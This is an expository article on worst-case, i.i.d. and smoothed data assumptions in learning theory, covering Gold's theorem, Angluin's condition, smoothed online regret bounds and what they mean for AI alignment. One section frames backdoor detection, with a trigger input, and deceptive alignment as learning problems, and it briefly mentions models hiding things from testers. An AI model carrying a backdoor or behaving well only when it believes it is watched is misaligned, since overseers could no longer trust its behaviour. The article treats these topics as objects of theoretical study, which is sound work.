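# Worst-case and distributional data assumptions in theoretical arguments about AI alignment

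## What a data assumption is, and where alignment arguments use one

A data assumption, or data model, is the part of a learning theorem that specifies how the examples a learner sees are chosen. Some theorems assume that an adversary chooses them to hurt the learner as much as possible. Others assume that they are drawn at random from one fixed distribution. A middle group assumes that an adversary chooses them but that some randomness is added to each choice. A task can be learnable under one of these assumptions but not under another.

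Such theorems bear on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists reasons why a model might do well on its training loss and still act unsafely, including shifted inputs, worst-case prompts from an adversary and misspecified reward signals. The first two break assumptions about where the data come from, while the third breaks the assumption that the examples reflect the right target.

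### The parts of a learning problem

Mark Gold's 1967 paper on language learning specified a class of possible languages (each a set of strings), a method of presenting information about one unknown language from the class, and a test of success. More generally, a learning problem has a domain X of possible inputs and a target, which is a subset K of X or, equivalently, a function f that labels members of K with 1 and all other inputs with 0. The learner considers a class H of hypotheses about the target, receives a stream of examples, and has to meet some standard of success.

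*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The domain is the positive integers, and hypothesis Lᵢ is the set of multiples of i. Suppose the target is L₂, the even numbers. A learner who has seen 4, 8 and 12 cannot tell L₁, L₂ and L₄ apart. Seeing 6 would rule out L₄, but no even number can rule out L₁, which contains every positive integer. A single labelled example, "3 is not in the target", would rule out L₁. Gold called a stream of members alone a text, and a stream that also marks non-members an informant.

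The order in which the parties choose can change a theorem completely. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, treat learning as a repeated game. In each round, the learner commits to a probability distribution over hypotheses, and the adversary picks a distribution over examples from a permitted set. The hypothesis and the example are then drawn at random from these distributions. If the adversary could see the learner's draw before choosing, it could pick an example on which that hypothesis fails, and the learner would gain nothing by randomizing. Theorists also distinguish oblivious adversaries, who fix all their choices before the game starts, from adaptive ones, who react to everything that has happened so far.

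The adversary in these arguments need not be a real opponent. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes its adversary as "shorthand for a universal quantifier", meaning that a guarantee against the adversary holds for every choice the adversary could have made. In alignment the opponent is sometimes real, for instance a person who writes prompts to break a model, or a model that hides something from its testers.

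### Four data models

| Data model | Order of moves | Limit on the choice | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial enumeration | The adversary fixes the target K, then lists its members | Every member of K must appear at some point, and nothing else may | Members of K, with no feedback on its answers |
| Adversary choosing inputs one by one | Each round: the adversary picks an input, the learner predicts its label, the adversary reveals the label | None on the inputs; under realizability, some hypothesis must fit all labels so far | Each input, then its label |
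| i.i.d. data | Someone fixes a distribution P, then chance draws every example from it | P never changes | Labelled examples, or members of K only |
| Smoothed data | Each round: the adversary picks a distribution, chance draws the input, the learner predicts, the label appears | No event may be more than 1/sigma times as likely as under a base distribution | Each input, then its label |

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) assumes adversarial enumeration. Given a countable list of candidate sets of strings L₁, L₂, L₃, …, the adversary secretly picks one as K and presents a sequence w₁, w₂, … of its members in which every member appears at least once. The learner may ask whether a string belongs to any particular Lᵢ, but not whether it belongs to K, because it does not know which candidate K is. The adversary can delay an informative example for any finite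 number of steps but must eventually present it, which helps the learner. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) removes this requirement and lets the adversary list only an infinite subset of K.

In online learning, an adversary chooses inputs one by one. In each round it shows an input xₜ, the learner predicts a label ŷₜ, and the adversary reveals the label yₜ. The learner has made a mistake if the two labels differ. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) compare this game with Gold's in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. Gold's adversary commits to a target in advance and must eventually show all of it. The online adversary doesn't have to show all of the target and can keep changing it, as long as some hypothesis still fits every label revealed so far. But the online learner gets both positive and negative labels, and finds out after each prediction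 whether it was right.

Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when the examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) are independent draws from one distribution P. Kalavasis and colleagues also use a version without labels that stays close to Gold's setting, in which strings are drawn from a distribution whose support, the set of strings with positive probability, is exactly K. Most theorems of this kind require the learner to cope with every possible P, so they still consider a worst case, but over distributions instead of individual examples. The assumption helps the learner mainly because its test examples come from the same P as its training examples.

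Smoothed data lie in between. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, call a distribution μ sigma-smooth if, for every event A,

μ(A) ≤ U(A)/σ,

where U is the uniform distribution and σ (sigma) lies between 0 and 1. Their results, like others in this literature, concern an adversary who picks a new sigma-smooth distribution in every round. On the interval from 0 to 1 with σ = 0.01, the adversary may put all its probability on a stretch of length 0.01, but on nothing shorter. With σ = 1 it has to use the uniform distribution itself, and as σ shrinks towards 0 the restriction fades away. Any known base distribution can take the place of the uniform one, as *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) notes.

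*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) treats three of these models as special cases of one framework, in which the adversary has a set 𝒰 of permitted input distributions. If 𝒰 contains every distribution, the adversary can pick any inputs. If it contains only one, the inputs are i.i.d., and if it consists of the sigma-smooth distributions, the data are smoothed. Adversarial enumeration does not fit this framework, since it also changes what the learner sees.

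### Standards of success

Success in the limit means that every answer is correct after some finite step t*. For identification, a correct answer is an index i with Lᵢ = K. For generation, it is a member of K that the adversary has not yet shown. The definition does not require a bound on t* that is known in advance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. A learner that guesses "even length" until it sees an odd-length string, and then switches for good, will be right from some step onwards whichever language is the target. But no number of examples fixed in advance guarantees a correct answer, because the adversary can delay the first odd-length string past that number.

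Stronger guarantees are possible with i.i.d. data. Let the error of a hypothesis h be the probability, under P, that h mislabels a fresh example. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning requires that, from n examples, the learner find a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, the error might have to be at most 1% for at least 95% of training samples. The same n must work for every P that the theorem covers. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) keeps the data i.i.d. and changes only this last requirement, letting the number of examples needed depend on P. Under mild conditions, some learner's expected error then goes to zero on every distribution that any measurable labelling rule fits, although no PAC guarantee is possible for so rich a class. How fast the error falls depends on P, so the rate can't be known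 in advance.

Regret is the usual standard when an adversary picks the inputs, because the adversary may choose labels that no hypothesis fits well. Regret after T rounds is the number of mistakes the learner has made minus the number made by the best single hypothesis in H. If the learner makes 130 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and the best hypothesis makes 100, the regret is 30. Theorists count a problem as learnable if regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. A learner can meet this standard and still be wrong often if every hypothesis in H is poor.

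### Realizability and two measures of richness

Realizability is the assumption that the true target is among the hypotheses the learner considers. If the learner considers only rules of the form "label x with 1 when x ≥ a", and the truth is "label x with 1 when x is between 2 and 5", realizability fails and no amount of data will produce the right rule. Realizability holds in Gold's model because the adversary must choose K from the list. Bousquet and colleagues use a slightly weaker assumption, that H contains hypotheses with error as close to zero as one likes.

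The amount of data needed to learn a class depends on how rich the class is. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of inputs the class can label in every possible way. The rules "x ≥ a" have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label but can never label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. In the realizable case, the best expected error a learner can guarantee over all distributions is on the order of the VC dimension divided by n.

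When an adversary picks the inputs, the corresponding measure is the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best deterministic learner in the realizable game. Formally, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree, with an input at each node and branches labeled 0 and 1, in which the labels along each path agree with some hypothesis. Blanchard and Kpotufe give the example of the class of functions that label at most k points 1. A learner that answers 0 on every new point will be wrong at most k times, and the adversary can force k errors on any learner. The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension and can be far larger. It is infinite for the rules "x ≥ a" on the interval from 0 to 1. However, Haghtalab and colleagues proved that a finite VC dimension is enough for low regret when the data are smoothed.

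### Three alignment questions as learning problems

Learning values means recovering a target, what people want, from examples of their choices, ratings or demonstrations. The hypotheses are candidate objectives. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, point out that a PAC guarantee relates performance on sampled examples only to expected performance under the same loss and the same distribution. Their example is a car that learns to imitate human drivers. Many people roll slowly through stop signs, so the demonstrations depart from the intended target. Hazards are also rare, so a model that predicts routine driving slightly better can score higher overall while handling hazards much worse. Even infinitely many examples from the same source would not fix either problem.

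Two formulations treat detecting deception as deciding whether a given model departs from a target. In Karbasi and colleagues' version, K contains all true statements, G contains everything a model can output, and the detector must decide whether G lies inside K. If K is the even numbers, for example, a model that produces multiples of 4 passes and one that produces multiples of 3 fails. Christiano and colleagues instead start from a clean function f and an altered function f*, which disagrees with f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs, including one called the trigger. The detector receives either f with a random input or f* with its trigger, and must tell which. The attacker chooses f before the trigger is drawn at random and f* afterwards, and the problem depends on this order. Neither formulation includes intent, so they cover only part of what people mean by deceptive alignment,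 in which a model behaves well only when it believes it is in training.

Safe generalization is a guarantee on inputs that the training data did not cover. As AISI notes, training data determine a model's behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, and infinitely many functions agree there but differ elsewhere. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector trained on grassy fields that fails on a cow standing on sand. The learner trains on a distribution D and must do well on another, D′. The smoothness condition limits the shift between them by requiring that no event be more than 1/σ times as likely under D′ as under D. This applies to the event that the model errs, so an error rate of ε in training becomes at most ε/σ in use. With ε = 0.1% and σ = 0.01, that is 10%. If D′ can put weight on inputs that never occur under D, the training error alone gives no bound.

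### Why positive and negative results need opposite assumptions

A positive result, which shows that some learner succeeds, is stronger when the data are worst-case, while a negative result, which shows that every learner fails, is stronger when the data are benign. Let V(𝒰) be the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee when the adversary may choose from the set 𝒰. Enlarging 𝒰 only adds to the adversary's options, so it cannot lower V(𝒰). A learner that succeeds on arbitrary inputs will therefore succeed on smoothed or i.i.d. ones, and a problem that no learner can solve on i.i.d. inputs is also unsolvable on arbitrary ones. Neither inference holds in reverse, because some problems can be solved on i.i.d. inputs but not on arbitrary ones.

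Karbasi and colleagues choose most of their assumptions with this in mind. Their detector gets uncorrupted examples and unlimited computing power and time, so nobody can blame a negative result on a lack of any of these. Adversarial enumeration, however, makes the detector's task harder. If a detector fails under it, the hostile order of presentation may be the cause, so one has to check whether the detector also fails on random data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan wanted to show that generation is possible, so for them the same data model was the demanding choice.

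The argument works only if one data model contains the other. Adversarial enumeration contains the i.i.d. version without labels, because a random stream is itself an enumeration of K with probability 1. If a string has probability p > 0, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero, and since K is countable, the stream will with probability 1 eventually list every member. Success in the limit on every enumeration therefore carries over to random streams, but Gold's theorem, a negative result about identification from enumerations, needs a separate argument before it applies to them. There is no such containment between enumeration and the online game. Kalavasis and colleagues construct a family of finite sets that a learner can identify in the limit from members alone, but on which an adversary can force infinitely many mistakes in the online game.

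The same reasoning applies to the standard of success. Being right in the limit is a weak requirement, so proving that no learner can meet it is a strong negative result. A proof that some learner does meet it doesn't establish how many examples that learner needs, and the number could be more than anyone could ever collect.

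## Identifying a target from examples: Gold's theorem and its random-data versions

A learner identifies a target set in the limit if, after finitely many examples, it names the set correctly and never changes its answer again. In 1967 Gold proved that for some simple classes of sets, no learner can identify every target in the class when it sees only members of the target, in an order that an adversary chooses. One such class consists of the sets Lₙ = {1, …, n} for every positive integer n, together with the set L∞ of all positive integers.

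A learner can identify large parts of this class. One that always guesses the smallest set in the class containing every number seen so far will identify every finite target, because the target's largest member must eventually appear. But if the target is L∞, it will never stop changing its guess. Another learner might switch to L∞ as soon as it sees a number of 1,000 or more. It identifies L∞ and the finite sets up to L₉₉₉, but fails on L₁₀₀₀ and every larger finite set.

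### How the adversary defeats every learner

Take any learner at all. The adversary builds its list of examples in stages:

1. It shows 1 over and over until the learner names L₁. An endless list of 1s is a valid enumeration of L₁, so a successful learner must name L₁ eventually.
2. It then shows 2 over and over until the learner names L₂. Some 1s followed by endless 2s are a valid enumeration of {1, 2}, so the learner must again respond.
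3. It continues with 3, 4 and so on, each time waiting for the learner to name Lₙ before it shows n + 1.

If every stage ends, the list contains exactly the positive integers, so it enumerates L∞. But the learner names a different finite set at each stage, so it changes its answer infinitely often and does not identify L∞. If some stage never ends, the adversary shows n forever, and the learner fails on Lₙ. In both cases, the learner fails on an enumeration of some target in the class.

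Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that the adversary does not need to know how the learner works. The learner is a fixed function from finite lists of examples to answers, so the bad list exists whether or not anyone could find it. The function may use unlimited memory and computing power, and may have any bias. Johnson proves the result for every class that contains an infinite chain of sets, each a proper subset of the next, along with the union of the whole chain. The complexity of the individual sets makes no difference. For instance, an infinite class of sets, no two of which share a member, is easy to identify because a single example determines the target.

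The regular languages are the sets of strings that a machine with finite memory can recognize. They include every finite set and many infinite ones, so by Gold's theorem this class can't be learned from members alone either. According to *Inductive Inference and Language Learning*, many researchers concluded that the same was true of every interesting class, and work on the question declined for almost a decade.

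### Angluin's tell-tale condition

Dana Angluin revived the subject by finding rich classes that a learner can identify, and in 1980 she worked out exactly which classes these are. Her condition requires every set L in the class to have a tell-tale, a finite subset T of L such that no set L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

In words, once the learner has seen all of T, no smaller candidate inside L can explain the examples.

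The number n alone is a tell-tale for Lₙ, since any set in the class that contains n also contains everything below it. L∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of positive integers has a largest member m and so fits inside Lₘ, which is smaller than L∞. The class of multiples from the earlier example, in which Lᵢ contains the multiples of i, does satisfy the condition. The number i is a tell-tale for Lᵢ, because any set in that class that contains i also contains every multiple of i. A learner can identify this class by naming the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far.

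For a general class, a learner can go through the list of candidates and name the first one that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale is among those examples. It never names a candidate that strictly contains the target, because that candidate's tell-tale cannot lie inside the smaller target. Candidates that lack some member of the target drop out when that member appears. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* that a learner that is a computer program also needs a way to find the tell-tales, and that the existence of tell-tales does not guarantee that a program can find them.

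### Labelled non-members, and a limit on the adversary

Gold also considered a learner who sees labelled non-members as well as members, which removes the obstacle. If the target is L₇, the adversary must eventually show the number 8 labelled "not in the target", which rules out L∞ and every larger finite set. *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition* (Clark and Lappin, 2010) describes Gold's general method. The learner lists the candidates in any order and always names the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target disagrees with the target about some string, and the adversary must eventually show that string. The learner therefore changes its answer at most once for each candidate ahead of the target.

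The labels alone account for the change, since nothing in this setting is random and the adversary still controls the order of the examples. Labels help with any class whose members the learner can list. This condition limits learners that are computer programs, because no program can list a decision procedure for every set that has one. Clark and Lappin state Gold's positive result for all such sets, while Johnson reports that for computable learners it covers a slightly smaller class, the primitive recursive languages.

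A limit on the adversary can have a similarly large effect without any labels. Suppose the enumeration must come from a program that fixes the length of each loop before the loop starts. Gold proved that a computable learner can then identify the class of all sets that a program can list, if the learner may answer with a program that lists the target. The learner names the first program of the permitted kind whose output matches the examples so far. Since the program that produces the examples also lists the target, the learner never has to rule out larger sets. Johnson calls this an anomaly in Gold's classification. The negative result holds again if the learner has to answer with a program that decides membership.

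### Random draws from an arbitrary distribution

Now suppose that the examples are i.i.d. draws from a distribution whose support is the target, and that the learner must succeed with probability 1 for every such distribution. Angluin showed in a 1988 technical report that this doesn't change which classes are identifiable: they are still exactly the ones that satisfy the tell-tale condition.

One half of this equivalence is easy, because a random stream will list every member of the target with probability 1. The other half is more surprising, since the timing of random examples doesn't depend on when the learner settles on a guess. On the integer class, however, an adversary who chooses the distribution can achieve much the same effect as waiting by how it sets the probabilities.

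If a learner identifies every finite set in the class, it will output L₁ after some number n₁ of draws when only 1 can occur. We then give 2 a probability so small that it probably won't appear in the first n₁ draws. The learner must still identify L₂, so at some later draw n₂ it is very likely to output L₂. We give 3 a probability so small that it probably won't appear in the first n₂ draws, and so on. If the probabilities shrink fast enough, the final distribution covers all the positive integers, but for every k the learner outputs Lₖ at draw nₖ with probability at least one half. So, with probability at least one half, the learner outputs finite sets infinitely often, although the target is L∞.

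The numbers show how little the learner can infer from what it has not seen. Suppose that only one draw in a million exceeds 5. The chance that 1,000 draws never exceed 5 is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999.

A thousand draws from this distribution over L∞ are therefore likely to all be 5 or less, as they would be if the target were L₅. More draws would eventually let a learner tell the two cases apart, but for any number of draws there is a distribution over L∞ that is just as hard to distinguish from L₅.

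Rossmanith (1999), in *Learning from Random Text*, likewise found that a model that allows every i.i.d. distribution stays close to Gold's. The random version does let us ask how quickly a learner converges. Rossmanith proved that the chance of late convergence can fall exponentially, but that convergence can in general be arbitrarily slow.

### Random draws from a known family

The answer changes if the learner knows something about the probabilities. Suppose that, whenever the target is L∞, the numbers 1, 2, 3, … have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. A single draw is then 5 or less with probability 31/32, and the chance that 1,000 draws never exceed 5 is

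(31/32)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

A learner who sees this happen can safely reject L∞. The examples are the same as before, and the absence of larger numbers is now strong evidence only because of what the learner knows about the distribution.

Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, showed that a learner can identify, with probability 1, any family of computable languages that a program can list, without knowing the exact probabilities of strings. The learner needs only a way to compute a lower bound on each string's probability in each candidate language.

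On the integer class, suppose the learner knows that each member k of the target has probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. After n draws, let m be the largest number so far. If m + 1 belonged to the target, the chance of its never having turned up would be at most

e^(−n/2^(m+1)).

The learner can name Lₘ when this bound is below 1/n², and L∞ otherwise. After 1,000 draws the threshold is 10⁻⁶. If the largest number so far is 5, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the learner names L₅. If it is 6, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the learner names L∞ for now. If the target is finite, the bound eventually falls below the threshold and stays there, although this takes about 44,000 draws for L₁₀. If the target is L∞, the probabilities of a wrong answer at each draw have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the learner makes only finitely many errors. The learner therefore identifies the class that Gold used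 in his proof, which showed that no learner can identify it from worst-case data.

The learner's success depends on the lower bound being true. If the target is L∞ but only one draw in a million exceeds 5, the learner will output a finite set after 1,000 draws with probability at least about 0.999.

Other results restrict the distribution in different ways. Rossmanith showed that when each target has one fixed distribution, a learner can identify the class of all sets that a program can list. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) gives an algorithm that almost surely identifies the distribution in the limit, provided the distribution belongs to a broad class defined by computability restrictions. Because a distribution determines its support, this also identifies the target. The proof relies on the strong law of large numbers, by which observed frequencies converge to the true probabilities.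 Similar results hold for a broad class of Markov chains, in which each example may depend on the one before, so the examples need not be independent.

### Grammars with probabilities and a prior

An early proposal for learning from random text came from James Horning's doctoral thesis, written at Stanford two years after Gold's paper. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, used grammars whose rules have probabilities, so that each grammar G determines both a set of sentences and how often each sentence occurs. The learner starts with a prior probability P(G) for every grammar and uses Bayes' theorem to update it on a sample D:

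P(G | D) ∝ P(G) × P(D | G).

The second factor penalizes grammars that are too permissive, because a grammar that spreads its probability over more sentences gives less to each. Clark and Lappin illustrate this with five types of sentence, of which the learner observes only three. A grammar that gives probability 1/3 to each of these three types fits the data better than one that gives 1/5 to each of the five. After 20 sentences, its likelihood is (5/3)²⁰, or about 27,000, times as high. Even a learner whose prior favoured the more permissive grammar by 1,000 to 1 would then prefer the stricter one by about 27 to 1.

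This approach needs no labelled non-members, but it needs a restricted set of distributions. The learner assumes that the sentences come from one of its candidate grammars, with the frequencies that the grammar predicts. Realizability therefore applies to the frequencies as well as to the set of sentences. If speakers avoid a construction for a reason the candidates cannot represent, the learner may wrongly conclude that it is ungrammatical. In practice, the learner also cannot treat every rare string as ungrammatical because, as Clark and Lappin point out, a language with infinitely many sentences must contain some that are rarer than common slips of the tongue.

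Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, extend the Bayesian approach to an ideal learner that considers every computable source of data and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. By a theorem of Ray Solomonoff's, if any mixture of computable and random processes produces the text, the expected squared errors in the learner's predictions have a finite sum over the infinite sequence. If that sum is S, the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 on at most 100 × S occasions. The examples need not be independent, so the theorem covers ordinary conversation, where an answer depends on the question before it. The learner's goal is easier than Gold's because it only has to predict the text well, without settling on a grammar. No computer could run this learner exactly, since finding the shortest description of an arbitrary sequence is not computable.

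Clark and Lappin quote Angluin's 1988 report as suggesting that "probabilistic data largely compensates for the absence of negative data". As they make clear, this compensation comes from restricting the distribution. It is therefore compatible with her result that random data leave the identifiable classes unchanged, because that result allows any distribution.

### A case where randomness alone matters

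Adversarial enumeration and arbitrary i.i.d. data are no longer equivalent if the learner must also protect the privacy of its examples. Mehrotra and colleagues proved this for differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the learner's answers. Replacing one example may change the probability of any event concerning the whole sequence of answers by at most a factor of e^ε, for a fixed ε > 0, so replacing k examples may change it by at most a factor of e^(kε).

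Their languages are infinite sets, so the finite sets in Gold's example do not qualify. Without a privacy requirement, a learner can easily identify a class with just two members, the even numbers and all the positive integers, by naming the even numbers until it sees an odd one. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that no private learner can identify this class from every enumeration. The same holds for any class containing two different sets that share infinitely many members, if one of the two has only finitely many members that the other lacks.

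In this example, the adversary starts by listing even numbers, and a successful learner will almost always name the even numbers. The adversary then replaces an occasional even number with an odd one, at increasingly distant times T₁, T₂, …, and lists the displaced even numbers later so that the list is complete. It chooses Tₖ late enough that, without any odd numbers, the learner would have probability at most e^(−2kε)/k² of naming the positive integers in at least half of the first Tₖ rounds. After k replacements, privacy keeps this probability at or below e^(−kε)/k². These bounds have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the learner names the positive integers in at least half of the first Tₖ rounds for only finitely many k. To identify the positive integers, it would have to do so for all but finitely many k.

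With i.i.d. draws, the adversary cannot space out the odd numbers in this way. If the odd numbers have total probability p, about pn of the first n draws will be odd. A learner can add enough random noise to hide the effect of any single draw and still detect a count that grows in proportion to n. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that private learners can identify, from i.i.d. data, every countable class that satisfies Angluin's condition. This holds for every distribution with the right support.

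Gold's and Angluin's learners can reject a hypothesis because of a single example, so it does not matter how rarely such examples occur. Under differential privacy, no single example can be decisive, and the learner has to rely on frequencies, which random data provide but an adversary can withhold. The theorem uses a strict form of differential privacy, and Mehrotra and colleagues leave more lenient forms as an open question.

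### The dispute over human language

Cognitive scientists have argued for decades about what Gold's theorem implies for children. Children are rarely told which strings of words are ungrammatical, so they learn from something close to members alone. Johnson sets out the argument that many people have drawn from this: without constraints on the candidate languages, learners who have no negative examples must fail; children have no negative examples and yet succeed; so there must be constraints, and these must be innate. In a passage that Clark and Lappin quote, the linguist Ken Wexler argued in 1999 that learning theory had shown that no learner could acquire human grammars unless there are tight limits on the forms those grammars can take.

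In *On Learnability*, a reply to the linguists Howard Lasnik and Noam Chomsky, the psychologist Willem Levelt (1979) wrote that one could avoid the theorem's conclusion either by changing the definitions of learnability and of the data or by reducing the class of possible grammars. Chomsky had suggested that universal grammar, the innate knowledge he attributes to children, might permit exactly 83 grammars. Gold had proved that a learner can identify any finite class of decidable languages from members alone. The learner orders the languages so that each comes before any that contain it, then names the first one that fits the examples. But Chomsky's 83 grammars were supposed to generate undecidable sets, so this result did not cover them, and Levelt argued that a small number of grammars would not by itself guarantee learnability.

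Several critics of the innateness argument got the theorem wrong. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist, attributed the unlearnability result to the complexity of individual grammars, but the proof depends only on how the candidate languages are related to one another. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues wrote as though a single language could be unlearnable, although a learner that always guesses that language identifies it. Others objected that children, unlike the learner they took Gold to have in mind, have biases and limited memories. As Johnson replies, the theorem covers every learner, including such learners.

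In 2002 the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children might escape Gold's theorem by predicting what they will hear and treating a failed prediction as evidence against the rule behind it. Johnson objects that the theorem applies to all learners, including those who learn this way. That is correct for adversarial enumeration, where the adversary can delay any sentence for as long as it likes. But Prinz's proposal can work if sentences come from a suitably restricted distribution, as the calculation with 1,000 draws illustrates, so Johnson's objection doesn't show that children cannot learn this way.

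Johnson's own criticism is that children's success in learning languages does not show that the class of human languages is identifiable in Gold's sense, a step that the argument for innate constraints needs. A class is identifiable if some learner converges on every possible enumeration, however long that takes. Johnson calls a class acquirable if almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, acquires the right language, or one sufficiently like it, between the ages of about one and five. By one estimate, a child hears 4,280,000 sentences while acquiring a language. Neither property implies the other, because identifiability requires success in far stranger environments and acquirability requires ordinary children to succeed within a few years.

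Clark and Lappin reach a similar conclusion. They consider Gold's model too demanding, because parents do not arrange their sentences to hinder their children's learning, and too generous, because it allows unlimited time and data. They also question whether human languages form a class to which the theorem applies. The theorem does not rule out learning the substitutable languages, a class that includes grammars for constructions such as relative clauses. Clark and Rémi Eyraud proved in 2007 that a simple algorithm can efficiently identify any language in this class from its members alone.

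These objections undermine the inference from Gold's theorem to innate grammar, but they do not show that children learn without strong prior constraints. A learner can treat the absence of a sentence as evidence only given some restriction on how speakers choose their sentences. A defender of innate grammar could reply that this restriction is itself innate knowledge. The strength of that reply depends on how specific to language the restriction has to be. A general preference for short descriptions, like Chater and Vitányi's, would apply equally to learning about anything else, whereas a list of 83 grammars would be specific to language. Gold's theorem does not settle which kind of restriction is needed, because it does not cover learners whose data come from a restricted distribution.

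The same puzzle has since come up for language models. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models learn to produce text from examples, although Gold's model rules out identifying even the regular languages. It cites Kleinberg and Mullainathan's explanation, which keeps the adversary but changes the standard of success. Generation in the limit requires the learner to produce new members of the target language, but not to identify it.

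## Predicting labels when an adversary picks the inputs

Labels remove the obstacle in Gold's model, where the learner only has to be right eventually, but they are not enough when the learner must predict each label before seeing it and every mistake counts. The standard example is learning a threshold a between 0 and 1, where an input x has label 1 if x ≥ a and 0 otherwise. The labelled inputs seen so far determine the label of every new input outside the gap between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. A sensible learner makes mistakes only in this gap, so the number of mistakes depends on how often new inputs land there.

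### One task under three data models

Suppose first that the inputs are i.i.d. draws from any distribution, which the learner doesn't need to know. After n examples, the next input falls in the gap only if it is the closest to a on its side among all n + 1 draws. At most two draws, one on each side, are the closest, and each draw is equally likely to be the last, so the chance of this is at most 2/(n + 1). Adding these chances gives at most 15 expected mistakes over 1,000 rounds and at most 29 over a million.

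An adversary who picks the inputs can always show the learner the midpoint of the gap in which the threshold could still lie, starting with 0.5. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary reveals the label 0, which puts the threshold above 0.5, and shows 0.75 next. If the learner now predicts 0, the adversary reveals 1 and shows 0.625. Each round produces a mistake and halves the gap, but the gap never closes, so some threshold always fits the labels. This is why the Littlestone dimension is infinite although the VC dimension is 1. If the adversary sets the labels by coin flips, even a learner that randomizes its predictions makes a mistake in half the rounds on average. A learner allowed to abstain could avoid mistakes against this adversary only by abstaining in every round.

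The adversary's power comes from its choice of inputs. Rakhlin and colleagues proved that if the inputs are i.i.d., regret stays within the classical bounds even when an adversary picks the labels. They also noted that the adversary's halving strategy needs unlimited precision. After 50 rounds the gap is shorter than 10⁻¹⁵.

Smoothing limits how precisely the adversary can place inputs. Let σ be 1/1,000 and the base distribution uniform, so that the adversary cannot put all its probability on a stretch shorter than 0.001. While the gap is much longer than that, the adversary can still roughly halve it by drawing an input from a short stretch around the middle. But 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so after about ten halvings the gap is no longer than the shortest permitted stretch, and the adversary can no longer control where in the gap an input lands. After one more halving, about half of its draws must miss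 the gap, and after another, about three quarters. Each further mistake takes roughly twice as long to cause as the one before.

We can turn this into an exact bound. Let the learner always predict the label that would leave the larger part of the gap open. A mistake then leaves at most half of the gap, so after m mistakes its length is at most 2⁻ᵐ, and the next input lands in it with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ/σ. Since a mistake doubles the quantity 2ᵐ, this quantity grows on average by at most

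2ᵐ × 2⁻ᵐ/σ = 1/σ

per round. Its expected value after T rounds is therefore at most 1 + T/σ, and because the logarithm is concave,

expected number of mistakes ≤ log₂(1 + T/σ).

With σ = 1/1,000 this comes to 20 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and 30 in a million, close to the i.i.d. figures.

### From running times to regret

Smoothed analysis began as an explanation of why some algorithms are fast in practice. The simplex method, which finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints, takes exponential time on specially constructed inputs but runs quickly on real ones. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng let an adversary choose the input and then perturbed it slightly at random, as measurement error might. They proved that the method's expected running time is then polynomial.

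Ten years later, Rakhlin and colleagues asked the same question about learnability. Spielman and Teng had studied one particular algorithm, whereas Rakhlin and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could achieve low regret on perturbed inputs. In their version of the threshold game, the adversary picks a point and uniform noise from an interval of width γ shifts it. The labels are arbitrary and need not fit any threshold. They proved that some learner has regret of at most

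2 + √(2T(4 ln T + ln(1/γ))).

Over a million rounds, the regret bound is about 11,200 for noise of width 10⁻³ and about 12,900 for noise of width 10⁻¹², so making the noise a billion times narrower raises the bound by only 15%. The proof divides the interval into bins so much narrower than the noise that two inputs are unlikely to share one. When no two inputs share a bin, thresholds at the bin boundaries can label the inputs in every way that the full class of thresholds can. There are finitely many bin boundaries, and standard methods give low regret for a finite list of thresholds.

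### The general bounds and the role of log(1/σ)

The theorem of Haghtalab and colleagues on classes of finite VC dimension answered a question that this work had left open. For a class of VC dimension d, their learner's regret against any adaptive smoothed adversary is at most about

√(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

leaving out factors that grow even more slowly. They also proved that whenever dσ ≤ 1, there is a class of VC dimension d on which every learner can be made to suffer regret of order

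√(Td log(1/(dσ))).

The learner used to prove the upper bound replaces the hypothesis class with a finite set of representatives and weights them by how well they have predicted so far. Each hypothesis agrees with some representative on all but a small fraction of uniformly drawn inputs. The risk is that an adaptive adversary will favor inputs on which a hypothesis and its representative disagree.

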